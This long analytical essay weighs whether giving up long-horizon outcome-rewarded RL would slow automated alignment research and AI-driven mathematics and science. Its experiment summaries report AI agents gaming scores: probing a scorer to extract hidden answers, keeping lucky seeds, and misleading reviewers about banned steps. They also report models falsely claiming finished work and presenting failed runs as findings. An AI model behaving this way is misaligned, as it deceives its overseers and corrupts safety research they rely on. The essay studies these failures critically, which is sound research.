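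Chinese official statements have begun to express more concern about AI. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

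These statements weaken the assumption that China would race ahead whatever the United States did, but they do not limit what Chinese companies may train. The only practical step the two governments have taken together so far is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei credits to the White House. The hotline cannot show either side how long the other's training episodes are, and an American developer that gave up long-horizon RL in the hope that Chinese companies would do the same would have no way to check whether they had.

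## Whether automated alignment research needs agents trained this way

Companies that will not slow down unless others do plan instead to have AI do much of the research on keeping AI safe. Anthropic argues that this is how safety research can keep pace as AI begins to build itself. If such research needs agents that can work alone for days, a developer that gave up long-horizon, outcome-rewarded RL might lose a safety tool as well as a product.

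### The plan and the dilemma

Jan Leike proposed in 2022 that developers aim first for a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Developers would use it to help align a superintelligence instead of trying to work out how to do so by hand. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adopts this goal because human researchers are slow and scarce, and because AI may speed up capabilities research faster than they can respond. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described GPT-6 Astra at its release as the automated research intern he had wanted.

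*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the plan. The plan starts with Agent 0, which can write code and run experiments. People have confirmed that Agent 0 is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 and human researchers then study the next model, Agent 1, and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2. People hand over more of the work with each generation.

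An error anywhere in this chain affects everything after it. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one such error in five generations would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The dilemma is how to make Agent 0 good enough at alignment research. Research takes persistence and planning, and long-horizon, outcome-rewarded RL is a leading method for teaching both, but some safety researchers expect it to produce cheating and hidden goals. An agent trained with this method may be able to do the research but produce results nobody should trust, while an agent trained without it may be easier to trust but too weak to help.

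Cheating would be a problem even if the agent had no hidden goals. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. A safety team might not notice a false result as readily as a customer notices a broken program, and might build on it.

### Which parts of the research have a result to score

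Long-horizon outcome rewards can help only with work that takes a long time and ends in something a developer can score. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts agree what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, on which they may not. Carlsmith similarly separates research that improves a number, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking about it. Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier company's AI researchers into six categories and more than 60 tasks, but a division into four parts is enough here.

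| Part of the research | Can the developer score the final result? | How long before the result is known |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Rarely, since nobody sees what the other questions would have yielded | Months or years |
| Writing and running experiments | Usually, by running the code or measuring the trained model | Minutes to days |
| Analysing results | Partly, by testing predictions on new data | Hours to weeks |
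| Judging arguments and combining evidence | Seldom, because experts disagree | Perhaps only after deployment |

The work in the second row looks most like the software repairs in the earlier training experiments. An agent asked to make a model deceive less often can train the model and then measure how often it deceives. Larger projects, such as the paper reproductions in *KLong*, are long and can also be scored.

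The last row is difficult both because people disagree and because separate pieces of evidence can share an error. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that Agent 1 is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to make this problem worse, because copies of one model share the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes.

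Training an agent on human approval does not discourage errors that its judges always miss, whether they approve finished papers or single steps, as in MONA. The mistakes that survive are therefore the ones people are least likely to catch.

Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement through repeated testing. Physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, for much of the nineteenth century, until experiments and relativity overturned it. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

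### Anthropic's first automated researchers

Anthropic has tested AI on alignment problems that do have a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labeled training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to use those labels to train a stronger model that performed as well as one trained on correct labels. The problem stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are.

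The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They used a total of 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. They worked in separate computing environments, shared their findings on a forum, and chose their own experiments.

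The 0.97 needs some discounting. Agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set guided their search. They also cheated in four ways that none of the team had predicted:

- They found shortcuts in the data. On mathematics problems, the most common answer was often the right one, so the agents could ignore the weak teacher.
- They tried many random seeds (the arbitrary starting settings of a training run), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
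- They extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.
- On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed both models.

Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under practical limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still cheated.

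The agents' methods carried over in some cases but not others. The team tried two of them on new mathematics and coding data, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. The team then used Anthropic's production training system to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4 that had scored 0.78 on a four-billion-parameter model, closing most of the gap. On Sonnet 4 it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's preferences badly, and they did not try richer ways of doing so. Still, the method has not yet made a commercial model safer.

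The agents did not choose the question, and they were poor at exploring a range of possible answers. When all nine chose their own starting points, they soon converged on a few familiar ideas. The group progressed faster and ended with better results when people gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

In the August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made cheating harder and broadened the human comparison. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, a monitor checked the code, and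 the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

Each benchmark score is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that a method closes. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which drops sharply if a method does badly on any one of them. A method that closes 60% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 60%, while one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average is also 60%. The team also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

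The best methods closed between 26% of the distance (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting a faulty measure of success). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and in almost all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns.

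For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On disguised harmful requests, the agents closed 67% of the distance and the best human idea closed 10%. The comparison favored the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing a score, about 150 times per failure, and the people could not. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates a method's performance on average. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing what to measure and agents searching for methods.

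Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference in August. Human directions had helped in April, but in that test people spread nine agents over different broad directions, whereas most August runs started from one specific proposal. Wen's team had also found that committing agents to detailed ideas in advance worked badly, because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. But the August test that gave five agents five different human ideas also showed no gain, so the value of human direction on problems like these remains doubtful.

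Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance. In ten it built training data to imitate the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned step (some attempts did more than one). Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard. Hidden test data and code review seem to have kept agents from benefiting by cheating, although the 2.4% includes only the cheating that monitors noticed. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection and that a more reward-seeking agent might.

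The last experiment was closer to the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is more encouraging than April's production test. But the agent had optimized its score on the same type of audit used to measure the 65%, and the early version had already learned from some alignment data. The team also did not check whether the gains would survive extensive RL on other tasks, the next step a frontier company would take.

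### What the experiments imply about training

Anthropic, which developed Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, uses RL heavily and has not published a comparison with agents trained without long-horizon outcome rewards. The results therefore show that current agents can do this work, but not that they needed such rewards in training.

In August, each attempt started a fresh session, and the agent carried over only a file of notes. Five agents making about 150 attempts in 48 hours spend at most 1.6 hours on each on average, including the half-hour of training, and every attempt ends with a score. That is close to the short, checkable episode that a developer could still reward under a cap. Over the full two days, the agents were searching, and a shared leaderboard and forum stored some of what they learned. When the team removed the forum in a test on flattery, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%,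 though they ran each version only once.

April's development runs are evidence for the opposite view. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps (propose an idea, plan, write code, test, train, analyse) than when they had no prescribed workflow. Without one, they first ran a small experiment to check the assumption behind an idea, and committed to full training only if the assumption held. Deciding when to do that is a skill that spans the whole project, and long episodes plausibly teach it better than short ones.

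The restriction would not remove the incentive to cheat in this kind of research. It limits how a developer trains the agent, but here the agent searches for whatever raises a score while its own parameters stay fixed. Keeping the best of 150 attempts selects for successful cheating much as a reward would. Using teams of agents may add to the problem, since Anthropic has also found that groups of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

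Wen and colleagues suggest using the complete logs as training data for later automated researchers. The logs record successes as well as the dead ends that published papers usually leave out. SFT on the logs would be a permitted way to teach research if the restriction allows developers to learn from RL-trained agents.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Anthropic's experiments fixed the question and the measure in advance. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research, analysing data and drafting short articles, which are closer to the other rows of the table. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each result against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the first round, in October, gave six models 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did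 best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

A score of 65% does not mean that the model did 65% of the job, because the missing items tended to be the harder ones. Every one of those results would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. Models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

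One failure shows why analysis is harder to delegate to AI agents than execution. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Because the code ran, GPT-6 Astra would still have received the full reward if it had been rewarded for finishing the experiment.

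The second round, in November, included newer models, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for a model that has to judge research or approve another agent's steps.

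The gap between two models that tie on benchmarks suggests that skill on scored tasks does not reliably transfer to open-ended work. The gap is not direct evidence about RL, since the models differ in many ways. Progress is also quick. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step.

### Four answers to the dilemma

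Carlsmith is the most optimistic about ordinary agents. Much alignment research is empirical, and people have a good record of judging empirical work, so Carlsmith argues that developers should automate that part first. They can then use the automated researchers to test ways of supervising conceptual work, such as breaking an evaluation into parts or having AI systems debate. Carlsmith does not expect this to be easy or safe by default, lists scheming, lack of time and lack of investment as serious ways to fail, and supports slowing capabilities work to make room for alignment research.

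Carlsmith argues that people judge work both by its content and by what they know about who produced it. A manager's review may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss a bug the employee hid on purpose, so the review is good enough only if the manager has reason to think nobody is hiding bugs. If avoiding long-horizon outcome rewards makes hidden goals less likely, then knowing that an agent was trained without such rewards makes the same review more reliable. A developer that gave up these rewards would then have a weaker AI researcher but could check its work with less effort.

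Carlsmith is also reassured that companies need to evaluate AI work in areas like biology and business strategy, and so will pay to solve the problem. One reader of the essay objected that they may not have to. An investor could give an AI $100,000, promise a reward if it returns $1 billion, and wait a year to check for fraud before paying. The investor doesn't need to be able to judge the AI's decisions, because failures come to light in time. This is a long-horizon outcome reward, and it could automate much of the economy without producing any method for judging alignment research, where nobody could punish the most important failure afterwards. Another reader added that capabilities research can ultimately be tested by the revenue it brings in, but alignment research has only fallible human judgement as a test.

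Carlsmith had partly anticipated the first objection, noting that such rewards arrive slowly and provide few examples to learn from. The reader replied that people manage to pursue billion-dollar goals without having practised on many. Neither point shows how well RL would work on tasks that long. But if the reader is right, market demand will improve long-horizon training faster than it improves the judges that a restricted developer needs.

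Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher, set a more limited goal in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). Human researchers need only build agents that are capable enough to replace them and trustworthy enough to take over the work on later problems. A developer would need evidence of both before handing over, and could rely partly on controls that stop an untrustworthy agent from doing harm.

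An agent can be honest and still make errors that nobody notices. Human researchers do too, so a defender of Clymer's approach can reply that agents only have to do no worse. Bowkis and colleagues answer that AI errors may be harder to find. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Agents also produce far more work than reviewers can read carefully. On this view, matching human experts on average is not enough to justify handing alignment research over to agents.

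Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would avoid agents for this work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions, gives a probability for each answer, and has no goals in the world. It would not learn from rewards for what happens after it answers, so it would comply with the restriction by design. Its output also suits the hardest part of the plan, the overall safety assessment, because that assessment is an estimate of a probability.

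A system that only answers questions cannot run experiments, though, and most of Anthropic's results came from running hundreds of them. A developer could repeatedly ask the system what to do next and carry out each answer, but that would make it an agent. Bengio and colleagues would use the Scientist AI to assist human researchers and to guard other agents, by estimating whether an action is likely to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. That seems workable, but another model would still have to run the experiments, and developers would still have to decide how to train it. The paper describes a design, so it cannot show how accurate the estimates would be on questions that have no known answer.

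The research nonprofit Ought argued for supervising process in 2022, before agents could do much research. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote that systems trained on final results would become strong where results are easy to measure and lag in areas where results are hard to measure, such as long-range forecasting, policy and theory. They argued that a system built from steps people understand could help in those areas too. Ought applied the idea in Elicit, an assistant for searching and summarizing scientific papers.

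However, machine-learning researchers have often found that training on the final result beats steps designed by people, and fixed workflows recently did poorly in Anthropic's development runs. A supporter of process supervision can answer that people only need to supervise the steps, as in MONA, and don't have to prescribe them. The same development runs offer some support for this. An automated search that picked ideas by score alone abandoned directions after one bad result, whereas an agent that read the training logs could see that a run had failed because of a bad setting, fix it and try again. Information about the process was useful even on a problem with a trustworthy score. But process supervision cannot supply a judge who knows which step of a theoretical argument is wrong.

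### Whether a restricted developer would fall behind on safety too

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests how much weaker agents slow researchers down. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours of active time to make a model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

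Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, within the two-to-five-month delay estimated earlier for shorter tasks. A restricted developer's researchers might therefore need nearly twice as many hours on work like this. But the experiment was a pilot on a single task with an exact measure of success, and Fable 5 belongs to a more capable class of model, so ordinary delays may add fewer hours.

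The effect on a whole research programme depends on how much of it resembles that task. Let x be the share of researchers' time, when they use the weaker model, that goes on such work, and suppose that the stronger model doesn't speed up the rest. The stronger model saves 1 − 4.4 ÷ 8 = 45% of that share, so

extra time with the weaker model = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.45x) − 1.

| Share of time on well-defined engineering | Extra time with the weaker model |
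|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 100% | 82% |

Teams that spend most of their time choosing questions and judging evidence would therefore still lose something, but less. The loss could grow as agents take over more of the engineering and run without people, because a better agent would then make a developer's processors more productive as well as its researchers.

If a developer gave up this training and its capabilities and safety research both slowed by 20%, it would be no worse prepared for its own next model, but it would be less prepared for a rival's and might have less to teach that rival. It could close part of the gap by renting a rival's agent for experiments. It would then depend on an agent produced by the training it distrusts, and would have to check the agent's work accordingly.

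### Whether alignment lacks a score that outcome training could use

Agents made rapid progress on weak-to-strong supervision and on the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, all of which have a score. The opposite claim, that outcome training helps alignment research least because the field has no trustworthy final score, is therefore too strong as a statement about the whole field.

Outcome rewards are harder to use for the parts of alignment research that decide whether a company should deploy a model. Nobody can reward an agent for correctly concluding that its successor is safe, because the true answer may not be known until it is too late. Choosing a research programme has a similar problem on a longer timescale. In both cases, the developer has to rely on better supervision or on skills carrying over from other tasks.

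Some people in the industry expect RL on an ever-wider range of checkable tasks to provide that carry-over. Bowkis and colleagues doubt it. Models write well, and writing is a fuzzy task, but people can easily tell good writing from bad and have trained models on those preferences. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. AI's recent proofs of famous conjectures are also weak evidence, because a program can check a proof.

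Based on the two questions in the table, the restriction would hurt safety research on long tasks with a score, such as building a large set of test environments, reproducing a published result or finding out how a model behaves over several days of work. Short tasks with a score can still use outcome rewards in short episodes, and long tasks without a score cannot use them properly, whatever the rules allow. Chen and colleagues expect studies of how models behave over several days to matter more, because some failures may appear only during agentic work that lasts that long. Each experiment would then be slow and expensive.

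This probably makes the loss to alignment research smaller than the loss to a company selling coding agents, whose most valuable jobs are mostly long and scorable. The loss to alignment research would be larger if long-horizon RL also taught general habits that help with unscored work, such as checking an assumption early or abandoning a bad idea. The Epoch results give little sign that it has done so reliably, since strong agents still relied on their first attempts.

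Chen and colleagues have released their code and benchmarks, so a team could measure this by running the same ten problems with two agents built on one open-weight base model, one trained with long-horizon RL and the other with the best permitted recipe at equal compute. Comparing the agents' safety gains and how often each cheated would show both sides of the dilemma. To cover the fuzzier parts of research, the team could also ask each agent to judge what the results meant in completed projects that neither model saw in training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this as a way to test judgement where the answer is already known.

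## Scientific discovery and cyber defence that would be forgone

A developer that gave up long-horizon, outcome-rewarded RL would also have weaker agents to offer mathematicians, scientists and the people who keep software secure. How much these users would lose depends on whether recent achievements needed agents trained over long episodes. Some might have come from a less expensive method, in which a search program calls a model many times for short answers and keeps the best.

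### What companies have disclosed about the 2026 mathematics results

OpenAI has published the most detail about its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

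Staff helped the agents by choosing the problem and telling some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved an easier question about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Staff later collected the best ideas from each group and shared them with the others. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent one another 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens.

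OpenAI did not say how it had trained the model. Training began on August 28, and by September 1 the company had seen a jump in performance large enough to justify the project. That is too little time to pretrain a frontier model, so the jump probably came from further training of an existing one, most likely with RL. The length of the training episodes is unknown. Older but more direct evidence comes from The Decoder, which in 2025 quoted OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek as saying that the RL system behind the company's mathematical olympiad model had also helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that wrote code for nearly ten hours in a contest.

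On October 6, OpenAI released 372 more results by the same internal model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

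One of the October results concerned the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n numbers, and OpenAI's takes very slightly fewer. On November 24 the company proved that the fastest possible method in one standard model of computation takes about n times the square root of log n steps (Andreas Maier, December 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*).

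The Yang–Mills result followed on October 26. OpenAI's proof shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem. Five outside physicists and mathematicians agreed to check the proof.

In August, Anthropic's best-documented project produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Anthropic's agents wrote the proof by following a published version of Wiles's argument, using a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. One researcher occasionally set priorities, but people wrote no mathematics and only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

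The company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof takes up about 15,000 pages in some 500 articles. Its agents also found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments (Axiom Math, October 2026, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*).

| Project | Agents | Time | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | Staff chose the problem, moved agents and shared ideas between groups |
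| Most of the 372 October results (OpenAI) | One per result | Computation equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, on average | One prompt |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Dozens | 11 days | Occasional priorities |
| Finite simple groups (Axiom Math) | Dozens | 24 days | Staff directed the agents |

### Search programs built on short model calls

Google DeepMind's FunSearch shows how much a model can discover without working for long on anything. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). People first write a scorer, which runs a program and returns a number, and a program with one short function left open. The software then repeats a loop:

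1. It picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring those that scored well, and shows them to the model in order of score.
2. The model writes a third version, usually 10 to 20 lines long.
3. The software runs the new version, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score.

Several separate collections of programs evolve side by side, and the software regularly replaces the worst collections with copies from the best. The model's parameters never change. Almost all of its suggestions are useless, but that hardly matters if the scorer is cheap. If each call has a chance p of producing an improvement, the chance of at least one in N calls is

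1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at one in a million and a million calls, this is 63%.

FunSearch used about that many calls on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points. The largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. It used Codey, a code model from before developers trained agents over long episodes.

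AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extends the loop to whole programs of hundreds of lines. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method. Google used it to recover 0.7% of the computing capacity in its data centres and to cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%.

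A restricted developer could keep all of this. But AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger models, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones, and AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model calls where FunSearch needed about a million. A weaker model with half the chance of success per call would need about twice as many calls. Those extra calls are an alignment tax of the kind Leike describes, and the tax stays manageable as long as the weaker model has some chance of success.

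### Which results a search program could have produced

A search program needs a scorer that can tell a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. Matrix multiplication shows a limit of this approach. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and the 1969 method gives ω = 2.807. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices, applied repeatedly, gives log₄ 48, or 2.792. Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's model proved in October that 9/4 is achievable and in November that nothing lower is. A search might in principle have found better and better algorithms, but no collection of algorithms can show that a faster one doesn't exist.

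A scorer that ran the October Fourier transform as a program would not have detected its speedup, although the transform is a construction and so looks like a better candidate for search. It replaces log n with (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a million numbers, log₂ n is about 20, so the saving is about three parts in ten trillion even if the new method has no extra overhead.

The two approaches can also work in sequence. The mathematician Terence Tao used AlphaEvolve to search for Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid, and it found a good construction in three dimensions. Tao then proved a general bound for three dimensions and above in a long argument, with help from conversations with another Google model, Gemini Deep Think.

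Lean allows a third arrangement because it can score each small step of a proof. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed when the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Later attempts succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped to build. The platform keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent picks a statement and submits a proof, which Lean accepts or rejects.

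The agents proved about 30,300 theorems with six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. A developer could reward an agent for each accepted theorem, in an episode far shorter than the 11-day project. The scaffold kept track of the long plan. The agents were poor at forecasting their own progress, but this didn't seem to matter much. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major component, which they finished that evening.

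This is the most favourable case for the restriction, because Wiles's argument already showed which theorems would be needed, so nobody had to judge whether a theorem would be useful. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a grant to produce the same computer-checked proof, said the result tells us nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

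New proofs have no such plan, and the October results point to hours of sustained reasoning by one agent. A cap on actions would allow outcome rewards for an agent that thinks for hours before giving one answer, as it would for Kimi-Dev's long replies, but a cap on tokens or hours would not. For mathematics, whether the cap counts actions, tokens or hours probably matters more than any other detail of the restriction.

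A well-organised team of agents can also make up for a smaller model. Google (2026) reported in August that teams running on the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems, one with a proof of more than 40 pages that was verified in Lean. But the teams worked for hours or days, and Google trains its models with RL, so the result is better evidence of the scaffold's value than of what a restricted model could do.

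Mathematics would lose little if only one developer gave up this training, because companies keep reaching the same results. The loss would be serious only if every leading developer did so. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a major conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation, on the same day in November. In August, OpenAI published ten advances by GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, said the public Claude Fable had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours. Nobody has published a controlled comparison, and reproducing a result is easier once someone has shown it can be done.

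### Building an instrument before using it

Experimental scientists may have to spend months building an instrument that reveals nothing until it is finished, a difficulty that mathematicians mostly avoid. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, August 2026) proves that a planner that scores each action only by the information it yields within a fixed number of steps can do arbitrarily badly on such problems.

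The example has one unknown, a yes-or-no answer, and two probes that each cost 1. The noisy probe is right with probability (1 + γ) ÷ 2, where γ is small. The precise probe is always right, but it becomes available only after a chain of construction steps that reveal nothing. If the planner looks d steps ahead, the chain has d + 1 steps.

Suppose the planner looks two steps ahead. After the first construction step it would still need two more and then the precise probe, so it sees no information within its horizon. The first step therefore looks exactly like paying for nothing, and the cheap probe always looks better. To be sure of the answer with an error rate of ε, the planner needs about

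probes = (1 − 2ε) × ln((1 − ε) ÷ ε) ÷ (γ × ln((1 + γ) ÷ (1 − γ))).

A probe that is right 51% of the time (γ = 0.02) must be used about 5,600 times to bring the error rate down to 1%. If each construction step takes as much effort as 10 probes, building the instrument and using it once takes as much as 31. The effort wasted by relying on the weak probe grows without limit as γ shrinks. Looking four steps ahead would solve this example, but any fixed lookahead is too short for some longer chain of steps.

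The theorem is about how a planner chooses and applies to training only by analogy, but the analogy points to a risk in one of the permitted substitutes. An agent rewarded at each step for visible progress would learn to prefer the cheap probe, much as the agents in Wu and colleagues' game learned to think only one clue ahead. MONA could avoid this problem because an overseer who knows what the instrument is for can approve building it. Hassoon and Dredze propose a similar remedy, adding a separate term to the score for capabilities the planner still has to acquire.

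They designed the example to expose the failure and do not claim that real science often contains long chains of this kind. Their result also excludes scores from language models that already favour building useful tools. A model that has read about microscopes may not need RL to learn that they are worth making.

### Discoveries that wait for people to check them

Agents' discoveries help only as fast as people can test and use them. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu's team concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such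 as testing and checking.

The seven hours saved are about 16% of a 45-hour week. If a restricted agent saved only half as much time, a scientist would lose three and a half hours a week. The estimates are self-reported and leave out discoveries that nobody would have attempted without AI. In most laboratory science, though, a better source of hypotheses would mainly lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. The loss would be larger if agents also learned to run the tests, because long experiments with measurable results are well suited to long-horizon outcome rewards.

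Mathematics has a similar backlog. A day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that, apparently, almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the conjectures, found the paper on it impossible to read without AI. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's later manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

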